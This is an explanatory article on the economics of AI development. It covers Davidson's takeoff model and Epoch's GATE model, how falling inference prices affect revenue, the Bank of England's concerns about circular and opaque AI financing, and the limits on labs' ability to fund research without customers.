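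The model also has no competitors, and its customers never run out of uses for AI. The length of a lap doesn't matter much when a is below 1. If computing power per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year and a lap takes two years, h is 1.96 per lap. With a at 0.5, computing power then grows 3.84-fold per lap, or 1.96-fold a year, the same yearly rate as with one-year laps. Growth does take longer to settle when laps are longer.

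### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson published a much more detailed model in January 2023. Davidson assumes that AI's abilities depend on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Scott Alexander explains on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the model has two feedback loops. Investors pay for larger training runs when they see impressive AI, and AI does a growing part of the research itself.

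Davidson models investors' change of mind as a single "wakeup time". Before it, only a few people who like taking risks fund AI, and spending grows at its existing rate. Afterwards, spending grows about as fast as munitions spending does in wartime, or as the chip industry did when investment was most intense. In the small model, a wakeup would raise the share that companies reinvest for several periods in a row.

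Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. His *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of all the workers.

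In his central estimate, this takes about three years, and within another year AI is far better than people at nearly all such tasks. He thought the step from 20% to 100% would most likely need about 10,000 times as much effective compute, with a range of 10 to a billion times. His median date for the end of the process was around 2043.

Davidson guessed that investors would wake up to AI's potential around 2034. When Alexander reviewed the model in 2023, he thought this was far too late and pointed out that a real wakeup would be gradual. Spending in 2026 supports both points. An earlier wakeup brings powerful AI sooner, but it could also slow the final stage, from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100%. If companies have already raised their spending a lot before that stage begins, they have less room to raise it further.

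Alexander also suspects that forecasters adjust complicated models until the dates agree with what people around them already believe. Davidson's model has 16 main settings and about 50 others, which leaves room for this. Alexander is less suspicious of the three-year result, because there was no popular opinion about it to copy. Most of the changes he tried to the model's settings moved the date of the surge in progress without removing it, but a preset group of conservative values did remove it.

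*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, models the whole economy. In one part, investment in chips and research increases effective compute. Another part converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers to do them. A third calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can choose the settings, so the model doesn't give a single forecast. Growth may accelerate as automation makes the economy richer and increases the investment available to fund more automation. But tasks that AI can't do, slow construction, limited energy or scarce land can slow growth.

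In Davidson's model, investors fail to recognize AI's value for years and then spend heavily. GATE replaces investors with an imaginary planner who divides output between consumption and investment to benefit people as much as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future. Epoch chose this approach to avoid guessing how competition between AI companies would work, but it means that GATE can't produce a bubble or a crash.

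Optional settings make GATE somewhat more realistic. One makes the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation needs, which should make investment more moderate. Another makes the planner ignore part of the benefit of research, much as a company does when its competitors can copy its ideas.

Epoch lists other limitations of GATE. The model leaves out the supply of training data, treats all improvements in algorithms as one number, and uses a fixed list of tasks, so automation never creates new ones. It also excludes productivity growth unrelated to AI. For these reasons, both models are better for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting next year's spending.

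### How falling prices affect revenue

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average.

Lower prices benefit customers, but they raise sellers' revenue only if customers buy enough extra. If a price falls 13-fold, customers must buy 13 times as much for revenue to stay the same. Economists measure how much demand responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant, a 13-fold price cut multiplies revenue by 13^(ε − 1).

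| Elasticity | Amount that customers buy | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6× | 0.28× |
| 0.8 | 7.8× | 0.60× |
| 1.0 | 13× | 1× |
| 1.2 | 22× | 1.7× |
| 1.5 | 47× | 3.6× |

When AI gets cheaper, a law firm that has it check only its most important contracts might check all of them, and then check each one several times. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals won't plan 13 times as many. Agents also use far more computing power than chatbots, and many jobs that were too expensive for them become worthwhile as the price falls.

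When costs fall, sellers can keep some of the saving as profit or charge the old price for a better model. Anthropic did cut some prices, and its sales grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. Without these cuts and its discounts for large customers, sales would have grown by about $6 billion if customers had used its models just as much. But some customers presumably used them more because of the cuts, so the lower prices probably reduced sales growth by less than the $600 million difference.

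### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

Cloud companies have started to borrow heavily for data centres. The Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by the largest ones to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. If chipmakers and data-centre operators are included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The large cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now total more than $4 trillion.

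Much of the money goes to Nvidia. Xinhua reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly sales had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with about 93% coming from data centres. In roughly the same three months, OpenAI and Anthropic together had sales of $27 billion. Much of the spending therefore depends on future sales, although the two figures need not match, because chips last for several years and serve other customers too.

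Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, more than half of its sales, so the same budget would buy much more computing power if competition forced Nvidia to charge less.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a supplier helps pay for its own sales. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, although nobody else has bought anything yet. Its shares may rise too, and it can then afford more deals like this. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres with Nvidia's products.

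A chipmaker can have good reason to invest in an AI company that buys its chips. The chipmaker gets a share of the AI company, and both companies profit if enough customers eventually pay for AI. If too few do, the chipmaker loses its investment and a large customer at the same time.

The financing is opaque because much of the debt belongs to separate companies, each set up for a single project. Such a company might borrow $20 billion to build a data centre, and a cloud company might promise to rent it and cover some of the lenders' losses. The debt may not appear on the cloud company's balance sheet, but the cloud company could still have to pay if the project failed, and readers of its accounts would find it hard to work out how much.

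The Bank worries that trouble could spread along these links. If investors expected less revenue from AI, share prices would fall, and data-centre projects might struggle to repay their lenders. Investors with losses on AI shares might then have to sell other assets, including government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for people with no connection to AI. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, and prices then partly recovered. The fall had little effect on other markets, but the Bank thinks a more severe one could spread further.

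AI companies and their investors usually reply that demand exceeds supply. There is good evidence that chips are scarce. Anthropic was willing to pay much more for computing power at short notice, and it limited how much customers could use Fable 5, both of which would make little sense if data centres were idle.

A shortage doesn't prove that a business is profitable. A bakery that sells bread for half of what it costs to make can sell out every morning and still lose money. Anthropic nearly covered its costs in the third quarter, even while paying extra for computing power, so demand for its products is strong evidence that the business can be profitable. OpenAI spent about twice as much as it earned, so demand at its current prices is much weaker evidence.

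A shortage in 2026 is also weak evidence of demand in 2029, when some of the data centres now under contract will be newly built. The Bank doesn't predict a crash, and it says AI investment has supported global growth. But it worries about how much damage a disappointment could do, which depends more on who has borrowed from whom than on whether chips are scarce this year.

### What could weaken the loop

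Customers might stop paying more for better models. A company that uses AI to sort invoices has no reason to pay extra for a model that can also prove theorems. In programming, AI has increased the amount of code written much more than the amount of finished software, so firms may decide they don't need more code until they can review and use what they have. In the small model, this would lower a, and computing power would grow more slowly.

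Competitors can also catch up before a model has paid for itself. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns a profit of $500 million a month until an open-weight model matches it and forces the price down. The developer makes $1 billion if that takes eight months but loses $1 billion if it takes four, even if the model sells well. Recent open-weight models have taken between four and ten months to catch up, depending on the test, so many developers could be close to the point where a new model no longer recovers its cost.

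Even with more money, AI developers can't immediately get more chips than manufacturers have made or more electricity than the grid can deliver. Davidson estimated that renting enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, and he expected the price to fall. But he warned that it could rise again once AI was adding trillions of dollars to the economy, because chipmakers might not be able to keep up with demand. At $30 an hour, AI that worked at human speed would cost more than many human workers.

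Credit could become more expensive too, partly because of AI. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. A company that borrows $100 billion for data centres pays $5 billion a year in interest at 5% and $8 billion at 8%. The higher rate would make some projects unprofitable even if their sales were as forecast.

Companies can also reduce the sales that fund further development by withholding models for safety reasons, as Anthropic began to do in November. Its older models still earn money, but they become less valuable as competitors release better ones, and the company must keep paying for the data centres it has ordered. If every leading company paused, none would lose customers to the others, but open-weight developers would have time to catch up.

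### Development without customers

Companies can also improve AI by using their best models for research, without selling them. Davidson roughly calculates how powerful this could be once AI can do everything a human researcher can. He assumes 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. He expects the easy ideas to be gone by the time AI matches these researchers, so a doubling might then take 100 times as much work, or four million years.

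But training such an AI would require an enormous number of chips. With only a tenth of those chips, the company could run 100 million copies of the AI. The next doubling would then take about two weeks by division, which Davidson rounds up to about a month. The company already owns the chips, so it doesn't need to sell anything first.

This calculation assumes that 100 million researchers can usefully work at once. In practice they would have to wait for experiments and training runs, and new chip factories would still take time to build. Davidson allows for these limits by using an exponent of −0.5 in a formula like the one Demirer and colleagues used for code and human work, where the exponent was −3. In a simple version with two equally important inputs, unlimited research labour with the same number of chips would raise research output at most fourfold, compared with a limit of 26% in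 the programming example.

A company that put research ahead of customers would also need money to operate. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line, and it raised another $81.3 billion in November. If it stopped selling and kept its costs at $17.5 billion a quarter, the money would last a little over three years. Savings from not serving customers would extend that somewhat. But its costs had just risen by 65% in one quarter, and if they kept rising at that rate, the money would run out within a year.
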